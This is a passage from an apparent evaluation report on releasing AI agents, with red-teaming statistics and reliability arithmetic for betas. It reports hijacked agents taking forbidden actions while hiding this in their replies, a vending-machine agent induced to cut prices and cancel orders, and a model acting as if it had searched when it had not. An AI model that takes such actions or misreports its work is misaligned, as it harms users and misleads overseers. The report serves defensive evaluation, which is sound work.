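Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested new attacks on twelve published defences. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

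The adaptive search program proposes a batch of attacks, scores how close each came to succeeding, and revises the promising ones, repeating the process many times. Two of the defences change the prompt, one by marking off the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted content. AgentDojo's stored attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model that its developers had trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The team also tested four filters, which are separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs. The search beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time, but it could see the filter's confidence score after each try, which an outsider usually can't. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters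 worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans as a group succeeded every time. So in 2025 it was reasonable to treat skilled people as the stronger test.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against a range of defending models, rewarding it for valid break-ins and the defenders for resisting. OpenAI then tested GPT-Red and human red-teamers against GPT-5.1 in scenarios rebuilt from a public competition. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. It also attacked a complete product, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item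 worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. A developer that reports "adaptive testing" without naming the attacker could mean anything from a weekend of human effort to a system like GPT-Red.

### What the public competitions found

Competitions bring in many outside attackers with a reason to win, which a developer can't easily do with its own team. Gray Swan ran one from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running 22 models, in 44 simulated workplaces and services. Contestants could argue with the agent directly or plant instructions in data that it would read. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and planted ones in 27.1%. For attacks meant to make the agent perform a forbidden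 action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%, respectively.

Contestants broke every model on every type of behavior they targeted. Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks. One try caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the behaviors, depending on the model, and ten tries raised the rate to close to 100% for most models, including models that had not been in the contest.

Gray Swan's follow-up competition in late 2025 concentrated on planted instructions and set a stricter standard for success. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and said nothing suspicious in its final reply. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Concealment matters for beta testing because a user whose agent falls for such an attack sees an ordinary answer and has nothing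 to report.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best record, with successful attacks in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. But those successes were spread over 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or about a third. A developer deciding on promotion needs the scenario figure at least as much as the attempt figure, since it is closer to a count of the distinct situations in which an attack can succeed.

The contest also shows which attacks are worth replaying. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore see a low attack success rate almost regardless of how secure the model is.

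These rates differ from those an ordinary user would face. The contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. On the other hand, contestants chose their own targets, a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, and most of the models ran with thinking switched off. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests are most useful for models that already withstand the known fixed attacks.

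For a promotion decision, the main weakness is that contestants attacked models in simulated environments, without the safeguards of a finished product. Gray Swan has begun to address this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition through August 2026 and describes a three-week bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The bounty targets production agent harnesses, which are much closer to the feature that users get.

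### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A developer that quotes only a 1% success rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. At that rate, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 87% in 200.

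The formula shows why small rates matter, but it predicts results poorly. The table compares its predictions with the tests described above. The CAISI row uses the five harmful tasks, which the testers attempted 25 times each.

| Test, without added safeguards | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
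| Opus 4.6, computer use, extended thinking | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 200 | About 75% | 17.5% |
| Opus 4.6, browser, extended thinking | 0.29% | 10 | 2.9% | 2.06% |

The observed figures are lower than the formula's every time, mostly because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in one scenario and no chance in nine others. The average is 1%, so the formula gives 63% after 100 attempts. However, 100 attempts on each scenario will almost certainly break the weak one and none of the others, for a success rate of 10%. But an attacker who needs only one way in can spend all 100 attempts on the weak scenario and is nearly certain to succeed, which is worse for the developer than the 63% the formula gives.

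Learning has the opposite effect, because an adaptive attacker's fiftieth attempt draws on the previous 49 and so should be more likely to succeed than the first. In the late-2025 competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. For several models it rose faster for a while, possibly because someone had found an approach that worked widely and was reusing it.

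Attempts on different users are also linked. Anthropic points out that one malicious text on a public page could compromise any agent that reads it. If a thousand users' agents visit the page, the text may work on nearly all of them or hardly any, because the attempts aren't independent. A developer that monitors for attacks can prevent further attempts by blocking the page, but only if it notices the first few victims.

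### Saturated tests and held-out tests

A test is saturated when products score too well on it for the results to distinguish a good product from a better one. The old computer-use test became saturated when no attacks succeeded against either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. A stronger attacker then succeeded against the same models on its first attempt 28.0% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 17.8% for Opus 4.6.

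Browser results for Opus 4.6 may have changed even more. Its system card says attacks succeeded in about 2% to 3% of scenarios without safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Anthropic's later Mythos Preview model, lists Opus 4.6 at 80.41% without safeguards and 7.43% with them. These second-hand figures should carry less weight than figures taken directly from a system card, but the change is in the same direction as the one for Opus 4.5 in Claude in Chrome.

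OpenAI's perfect connector scores look similar. In August 2026 the company added results for GPT-Red to the GPT-5.6 card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in content that an agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna scored best of the three here, after scoring worst against the known search and function-call attacks. The differences are small, but a developer choosing a model for an agent would have picked differently depending on the test.

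Saturated tests are still useful for detecting when a new version of a feature has broken something. But they shouldn't count for much in a decision to give the feature more users or more access.

A related problem is that developers improve on whatever they can see, so a held-out test is better evidence than one they have practised on. Gray Swan tests Anthropic's models on attacks from its spring 2025 competition without showing the company the scenarios or the models' responses. On this test, extended thinking raised the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 after 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7%, whereas it had made earlier Claude models more resistant. The drawback is that Anthropic could not investigate the cause, because it had no access to the material. The result may also be noise, since the test has only 19 scenarios.

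A test can also be only partly held out. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then used GPT-Red to measure the result. It kept the test environments out of training, which is good practice, but the model had already trained against that attacker. Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. A different attacker of equal skill might do better. Competition data raises the same issue, because Gray Swan passes successful attacks to the companies whose models they beat. This helps the companies fix the flaws but makes those attacks much less useful as a later test.

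The number of scenarios in a red-team test deserves more attention than it gets. Every 200-attempt figure that Anthropic gives for computer use is a multiple of one-fourteenth: 78.6% is 11 out of 14, and 57.1% is 8 out of 14. The test therefore probably had 14 goals. At 200 attempts each, that could mean up to 2,800 attacks, but as evidence of how broadly the feature is secure, they are closer to 14 observations. Sonnet 4.6 shows how rough the results are. After 200 attempts, attacks had succeeded on more goals with safeguards (50.0%) than without them (42.9%), but the difference is one goal, which is too little to conclude that the safeguards do harm.

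The browser test makes ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. The total of 3,890 attacks is not much larger than 2,800, but it covers far more situations and tests each much less persistently. A developer needs some of each approach. Broad testing can reveal a cell where attacks succeed easily, but only persistent testing can show whether the others withstand a determined attacker.

### What a failed attack is worth

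One successful attack in a serious category can be reason enough to delay a release. A result of no successful attacks is harder to interpret because, as Nasr and colleagues say, an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

A red team's failure to find a successful attack can prove almost nothing. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a paper on automated prompt injection, tested two published methods that train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each successful attack. Against leading models, neither method found a successful attack, so the attacker had no rewards to learn from. A developer could have run either method and truthfully reported an attack success rate of 0%. GPT-Red also learned by reinforcement, but OpenAI gave it as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, and it broke nearly every model it faced, up to and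 including GPT-5.5. The value of a clean result depends on the effort behind it, so it should come with an account of who attacked, what they knew, how long they tried and which cells they never reached.

Developers can reasonably reply that few defences are unbreakable, and that one which makes attacks take more effort will stop most would-be attackers. By this measure, agents have improved. Contestants in the late-2025 competition needed about 12 attempts for each success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Opus 4.5. OpenAI reports that an attack imitating the model's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On a Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the browser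 test that the headline refers to, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues would set a higher standard. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day. That standard is sensible for judging a claim to have solved the problem, but it is probably too strict for a release decision, where an attack that costs thousands of dollars and exposes only routine calendar entries is not much of a threat.

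The more serious problem with the argument from cost is that attacks can be reused. In the late-2025 competition, the most widely effective template presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel. With only small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and one contestant supplied every version. Such a template may take great effort to find, but anyone who has it can copy it with almost no work. For the email agent, a rising cost per success is good evidence about an attack tailored to one person's mailbox, because all the attacker's effort goes toward a single victim, but much weaker evidence about an attack that fits in a newsletter and reaches 100,000 inboxes.

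## How many incident-free sessions are enough?

Red-team tests measure how an agent copes with attackers. To learn how often it goes wrong in ordinary work, a developer has to count incidents in real use, and a beta is usually the first chance to do so on any scale. A beta with no recorded incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because some incidents go unnoticed and because a beta is tiny compared with a full release. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, found no widely accepted standard for judging whether tests of an agent are adequate, and teams use their own thresholds.

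### Deciding what to count

A developer should define what counts as an incident before the beta starts, because a narrow definition becomes tempting once a launch date is near. The definition needs severity bands. For an email agent, the lowest band might cover mistakes that a user can undo in minutes, such as a wrong label. A middle band might cover mistakes that take real work to repair, such as a week of meetings moved to the wrong days. The top band would cover harm that nobody can undo, such as a private file sent to a stranger.

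Legal definitions are little help here. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets AI laws in California and the European Union, deals with risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI's internal response plan has a broader scope, but laws aimed at catastrophes won't produce a public count of smaller failures, such as misdirected emails.

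Someone also has to notice an incident before it can be counted. OpenAI says it may learn of one through automated monitoring, its own staff, users' complaints, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. All of these can miss quiet failures. Huo and colleagues point out that an agent can fail silently, and that an early bad decision may cause visible trouble only many steps later. Many failures show up only in the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. A developer that wants a believable count of incidents should therefore read a random sample of sessions that nobody complained about.

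Road crash data give some idea of how many incidents a count can miss. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of what it would take to prove self-driving cars reliable, gives a US rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated true rate of 382. By that estimate, about half of crashes go unreported, even though a crash leaves a damaged car and often an insurance claim. A misdirected email may be even easier to miss, because it may leave no trace that its sender sees.

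Near misses belong in a separate count. If the agent proposes sending a contract to the wrong client and the user clicks "no", the user comes to no harm, but the agent still made the mistake and only the approval prompt stopped it. A beta could end with no incidents and 300 such refusals. If the developer plans to remove approvals at promotion, the refusals are much better evidence of what will happen next than the lack of incidents.

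### The same record with four denominators

Suppose 1,000 people test the email agent for eight weeks, and each starts 20 sessions a week, for a total of 160,000 sessions. A session is one task, from request to final report. Across these sessions, the agent makes 4 million tool calls and sends 4,000 emails. Eight of the emails go to the wrong person, each from a different tester's account.

| Denominator | Total in the beta | Incident rate |
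|---|---|---|
| Testers | 1,000 | 1 in 125 |
| Sessions | 160,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Tool calls | 4 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Emails sent | 4,000 | 1 in 500 |

The developer could truthfully advertise that 99.9998% of the agent's tool calls caused no incident, even though the agent misdirected mail for one tester in 125.

Tool calls are the worst of the four denominators because most of them only read something and could never have misdirected an email. If an update made the agent read every message twice, the number of tool calls might double, which would halve the incident rate even though the agent still misdirected the same eight emails.

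For a decision about permission to send, the best denominator is the number of emails sent, because only sending can cause this harm. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes a similar point about aircraft. Flight-control software failures are most likely to endanger a plane at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. Sessions are still useful for predicting the total after release, because a developer can usually forecast how many there will be.

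Published accounts of agent incidents often omit the total number of sessions, as in the case of Meta's Muse giving away a home address. The AI Agent Index lists eight products with known incidents or security concerns, but that count doesn't measure how often incidents happen, because an agent with one incident in a thousand sessions would add as much to it as an agent with one in a billion.

OpenAI has shown that a developer can do better, at least for chat. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives rates of misbehavior per 100,000 ChatGPT responses for 20 categories, but its figures exclude the company's coding agent.

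### The rule of three

Now suppose the same beta ends with no incidents. Assume that every session has the same chance p of an incident and that sessions are independent, so that an incident in one does not change the chance in another. By the same formula as for repeated attacks, the chance that n sessions in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

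(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 160,000 sessions without an incident give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.9 incidents per 100,000 sessions. If the developer then released the agent to 5 million people who used it as often as the testers did, there would be 100 million sessions a week. An incident rate at the bound would produce about 1,900 incidents a week.

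The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. But a feature can finish beta without incidents and still cause many after release. At a true rate of 1 incident per 100,000 sessions, the public would experience 1,000 incidents a week, yet about one in five betas of this size would finish without any.

If testers do find an incident, the bound comes from the chance of seeing one or none, and it rises to about 4.7/n.

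| Incidents in 160,000 sessions | Upper bound | Per 100,000 sessions | Possible incidents a week after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.9 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 3.0 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 3.9 | 3,900 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 6.6 | 6,600 |

Going from no incidents to one raises the bound by only a little over half. A rule that any incident blocks promotion would therefore treat two similar records very differently, and it would reward developers who looked less carefully for incidents.

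Poor detection can raise the bound more than an extra incident does. If the developer notices only a fraction d of incidents, the bound after a beta with no observed incidents becomes 3/(d × n). If the developer notices a quarter of incidents, the bound is 7.5 per 100,000 sessions, or 7,500 a week after release, which is higher than the bound after five incidents with perfect detection. A developer can estimate d by inserting known failures into its logs and checking how many its monitors and reviewers find.

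Williams and colleagues built imperfect detection into a similar calculation. Before examining about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur more than 2.86 times per 100,000 responses. This threshold is 20/n, where n is the number of responses. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only after it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten kinds. The rule of three, 3/n, would have given a threshold of 0.43 per 100,000.

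More testers would lower the bound, but getting it down to 100 incidents a week requires 3 million clean sessions, or 18,750 testers for eight weeks. Getting it down to one a week requires 300 million clean sessions, which would take the original 1,000 testers nearly 290 years.

### When sessions are not independent or identical

The 160,000 sessions came from only 1,000 people. If an agent fails whenever two contacts share a name, a tester without such contacts can run 160 sessions and never trigger the fault. In the extreme case, where a fault depends entirely on the user's setup, the beta amounts to 1,000 observations. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.3% of users, or 15,000 people out of 5 million. The true bound is usually somewhere between the two calculations, but we can't tell where from a beta with no incidents, because there are no failures to check for clustering.

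Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied this problem using a safety system for a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming independent tests can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test. Their method accounts for the assessor's doubts about independence, which gives a more cautious bound.

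The beta sessions also have to resemble the sessions that follow release. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), each case should be as likely to appear in testing as in real operation. A beta made up of keen volunteers may not meet that condition.

Changing the agent during the beta also weakens the evidence. If the developer switches models after four weeks, only 80,000 sessions involve the version it wants to promote, and the bound doubles to 3.7 per 100,000. If it changes the agent's instructions every week, only 20,000 sessions involve the final version, and the bound rises to 15 per 100,000. Even a bug fix counts as a change. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make software, and that only a long run without failures after a fix seems to justify confidence in it.

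Discarding all earlier sessions may be too strict when the change is small, but nobody has a convincing way to measure how much of the old evidence still applies. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes freezing each new version before testing it on fresh cases and comparing its protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version. The reference stays fixed because small declines can add up to a large one if each version only has to be almost as good as the last. Lonkar has tested the idea in simulation but not on a real agent.

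If no attackers targeted the beta, the number of relevant sessions is zero and 3/n is undefined, so the calculation can't put a limit on the risk of attack.

The overall incident rate also doesn't account for the size of losses. Suppose one session in 100,000 causes a nuisance that costs $20 to fix, and one in 10 million causes a loss of $500,000. At 100 million sessions a week, the nuisances would cost $20,000 a week and the large losses $5 million. The beta would probably include a nuisance or two, but it would have only a 1.6% chance of including a large loss. A developer that looked only at the overall incident rate would be measuring less than 1% of the expected harm. It should bound the incident rate separately for each severity band. For the top band, it will usually have to limit what the agent can do, because no practical beta is long enough to establish a useful bound.

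### Looking at the results every week

Developers usually check the results during a beta. Suppose the developer will promote the agent after any run of 160,000 clean sessions, and restarts the count after each incident. If the true incident rate equals the rule-of-three bound, each run has a 5% chance of reaching 160,000. If the fixes between runs don't lower that rate, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is 40%. The developer would then cite 160,000 clean sessions since the last fix as if they had come from a single attempt.

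Sequential methods let a developer check the results repeatedly by setting the stopping rules in advance. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test is the classic example. The developer chooses an acceptable incident rate, say 0.5 per 100,000 sessions, and an unacceptable one, say 2 per 100,000. After each session, it calculates how much more likely the record so far would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. If that ratio rises to 19, the developer holds the feature back. If it falls to 1/19, the developer promotes the feature, and between those limits testing continues. These limits keep the chance of promoting a feature with the unacceptable rate to roughly 5%, and likewise the chance of holding back one with the acceptable rate.

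At those rates, the developer can promote the feature after about 196,000 incident-free sessions, which would take 1,000 testers just under ten weeks. Each incident adds about 92,000 sessions to the total required, and three incidents within the first 80,000 sessions end the test with a decision against promotion. Because everyone knows these effects beforehand, nobody needs to argue about whether an incident counts against the launch.

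*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts Wald's test to check whether an update has made an agent worse, and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. In experiments with five models, the adapted test needed 78% fewer trials than a test of fixed size. But Bhardwaj was testing for much more common failures. Even a fixed-size test needs only about 100 trials to detect a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate, and a similar saving would not make it easy to test for one-in-100,000 incidents.

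Lonkar also points to two alternatives. Confidence sequences are bounds that stay valid however often someone checks them. Alpha-spending divides the permitted 5% error among planned looks. The simplest version divides it equally, so each of eight weekly looks gets 0.625%. The bound after eight clean weeks is then about 5.1/n, or 3.2 per 100,000 sessions instead of 1.9. It is higher because the team can promote the feature in any of the eight weeks.

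### What testing could not prove about aircraft and cars

Engineers met the same arithmetic long before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should conclude after it had run for a time t₀ without failing. Their answer for the chance that it runs for a further time t is:

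t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a thousand clean hours give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion more would require a billion clean hours first. By the same rule, the email agent's beta of 160,000 clean sessions gives even odds of another 160,000. At 100 million sessions a week, the public would use the agent that many times in about 16 minutes.

An observer can start with a more favourable opinion, based on good engineering or a record of similar products. But in one of their examples, where the target was a million hours and the test lasted a thousand, the observer essentially had to believe beforehand that the product met the target, and the test added very little to that belief.

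Testing also has diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini present data from a command and control system in which total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running. Such a fault would almost never appear in a beta, but software running continuously on 5,000 machines would hit it about once a year.

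Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, since developers test them in public before release. Americans suffer 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the paper was written, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

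Measuring an incident rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a ceiling, and the time grows as the product gets safer. Kalra and Paddock find that a developer would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%, and that this would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. The same calculation for an agent with one incident per 100,000 sessions gives 9.6 million sessions, or about nine years with 1,000 testers.

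Testing can still provide useful evidence about more common failures. Kalra and Paddock thought that a few million miles could be enough to show acceptable rates of injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths. An eight-week beta can likewise give useful bounds on the rates of wrong labels and misplaced files. Software also accumulates use far faster than cars do, which is why developers often widen a release in stages and keep measuring. The email agent would run about 14 million sessions on its first day of full release.

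Simulation is another way to get more sessions. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt then is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that marks each result right or wrong can be trusted. They also say that the reliability a developer can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence needed, and that their work is often misread as setting a fixed limit for everyone.

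### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A single safe response doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. One request might produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries and another once in a billion, but both will probably look safe if a tester tries each once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences in probability to predict failures at a scale far beyond the test.

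They start by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behavior on a single try. They can do this by running the query many times or, with less compute, by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer. They then fit a line to the ten riskiest queries on a logarithmic scale and extend it to the even riskier queries expected in a larger deployment. The approach comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples.

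As a hypothetical example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and one query in 1,000 has at least 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 0.75, from −4 to −3. If the pattern holds, one query in 10,000 will reach 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 1 in 180, and one in 100,000 will reach about 1 in 50. A developer that tested only 1,000 queries, and perhaps saw no failures, can then expect that among 100,000 queries there will be one that fails about once in 50 tries.

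Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to predict the highest probability of eliciting such instructions among 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider set of tests, including some that started from only 100 queries, 72% were that close. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. A tenfold error is large, but 900 queries judged pass or fail, with no failures, would have given only an upper limit on the failure rate.

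The experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 160,000 beta sessions to 100 million a week is an increase of about 625 times, which is within the range tested as a ratio but not in absolute size. The bigger obstacle is that Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They didn't study users who change their habits or attackers who adapt. They also tested text answers and multiple-choice questions, not agents with tools.

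Later work has reduced the number of samples each estimate needs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often, then corrects for the alteration. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model repeatedly. The paper also shows that harmless rewording can change the risk. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% when another model paraphrased the request. A developer that tests one wording of "tidy my inbox" may therefore learn little about other wordings. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have, and the experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering.

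Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance of rare model behavior without access to the model's internals. They break a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a one-in-10,000 result becomes four steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 produce extremely long answers. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

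The work by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI is the most directly useful for a promotion decision. They take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next response, and count how often it misbehaves. Most of their forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. When a rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's.

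Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated environment and the real one. This is a serious problem for agents, because a realistic replay has to include the files, websites and accounts that the agent would have found.

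OpenAI has made some progress in simulating realistic sessions with its coding agent. It used another model to imitate the tools' responses, and gave that model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. When a third model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked the extra material, the simulated session was chosen only 11.6% of the time.

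Replaying past conversations can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They also warn that old conversations may not trigger risks that come with new abilities. For example, if an email agent has only ever saved drafts, there are no sessions to replay in which it sent mail.

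## Do volunteer testers predict what happens with everyone else?

The rule of three assumes that beta sessions resemble those after release. But the traits that lead people to volunteer for a beta can also affect how often an agent goes wrong, how much damage it does and whether anyone tells the developer. Some of these traits make the agent look safer in beta than it will be after release, and others make it look less safe, so a fixed safety margin won't correct for them.

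### How volunteers differ

For the email agent, the likely differences look like this:

| Trait | Typical volunteer | Effect on the beta record |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Writes precise requests and spots a wrong recipient | Too good |
| Tasks | Tries hard and unusual jobs, or only trivial ones | Too bad with hard jobs, too good with trivial ones |
| Connected accounts | Often links a spare mailbox with little in it | Too good, especially on severity |
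| Attention to warnings | Reads the launch notes and the approval prompts | Too good |
| Willingness to report | Reports faults that most people would ignore | Too bad, compared with what the public will report |
| Value to attackers | Belongs to a group too small to be worth attacking | Too good |

A developer can add to these differences. Anthropic asked for pilot users of its browser extension whose setups were not sensitive. This was responsible, but it meant that the pilot would reveal less about severe losses.

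Developers can misread incident reports after launch if the public reports a smaller share of incidents than testers did. Suppose testers report half of the incidents they experience and the public reports one in ten. If the true incident rate stays the same, reports per session will fall by 80% at release, and the launch team may conclude that the agent has improved.

*A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues, 2018) compared about 77,000 beta installations of an ESET security product with about 499,000 standard ones. Testers were more often IT technicians and rated their computer skills somewhat higher. They were also slightly more likely to think computers were safe from online attack. The two groups had nearly the same hardware, and only 52 standard users had a combination of hardware and operating system that no tester had. The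 largest difference was in where people lived. Iran accounted for 16.2% of standard users and 3.0% of testers, and the United States for 10.1% and 2.0%.

Stavova and colleagues concluded that the testers represented standard users reasonably well, and that a company able to attract so many testers could accept anyone who applied. This applies only partly to agents. Security software mostly runs in the background, so testers with similar hardware to other users will reveal many of the possible problems. An agent's mistakes depend much more on what people ask for, which accounts they connect and whether they check the result. Geography may also matter more. An email agent that reads 03/04 as March 4 would do well in an American beta but put meetings in the wrong month for British users, who mean 3 April.

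### Experience changes how people supervise

People also change as they use an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on the company's API. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

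Experienced users check fewer actions in advance, which lets more of the agent's mistakes through, but they also watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise agents, not as neglect.

That may be right, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. And stopping an agent halfway helps most when the user can undo what it has done. Someone who sees Claude Code editing the wrong file can usually restore it, but interrupting an agent after it has sent an email doesn't reverse the sending.

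The most experienced users in the study are also an unusual group. The figures cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably quit long before reaching that number. Part of the difference between 20% and 40% may therefore reflect who stayed rather than what they learned.

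In a sample of just under a million tool calls on the API, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so the low average is little reassurance to a developer whose agent sends email.

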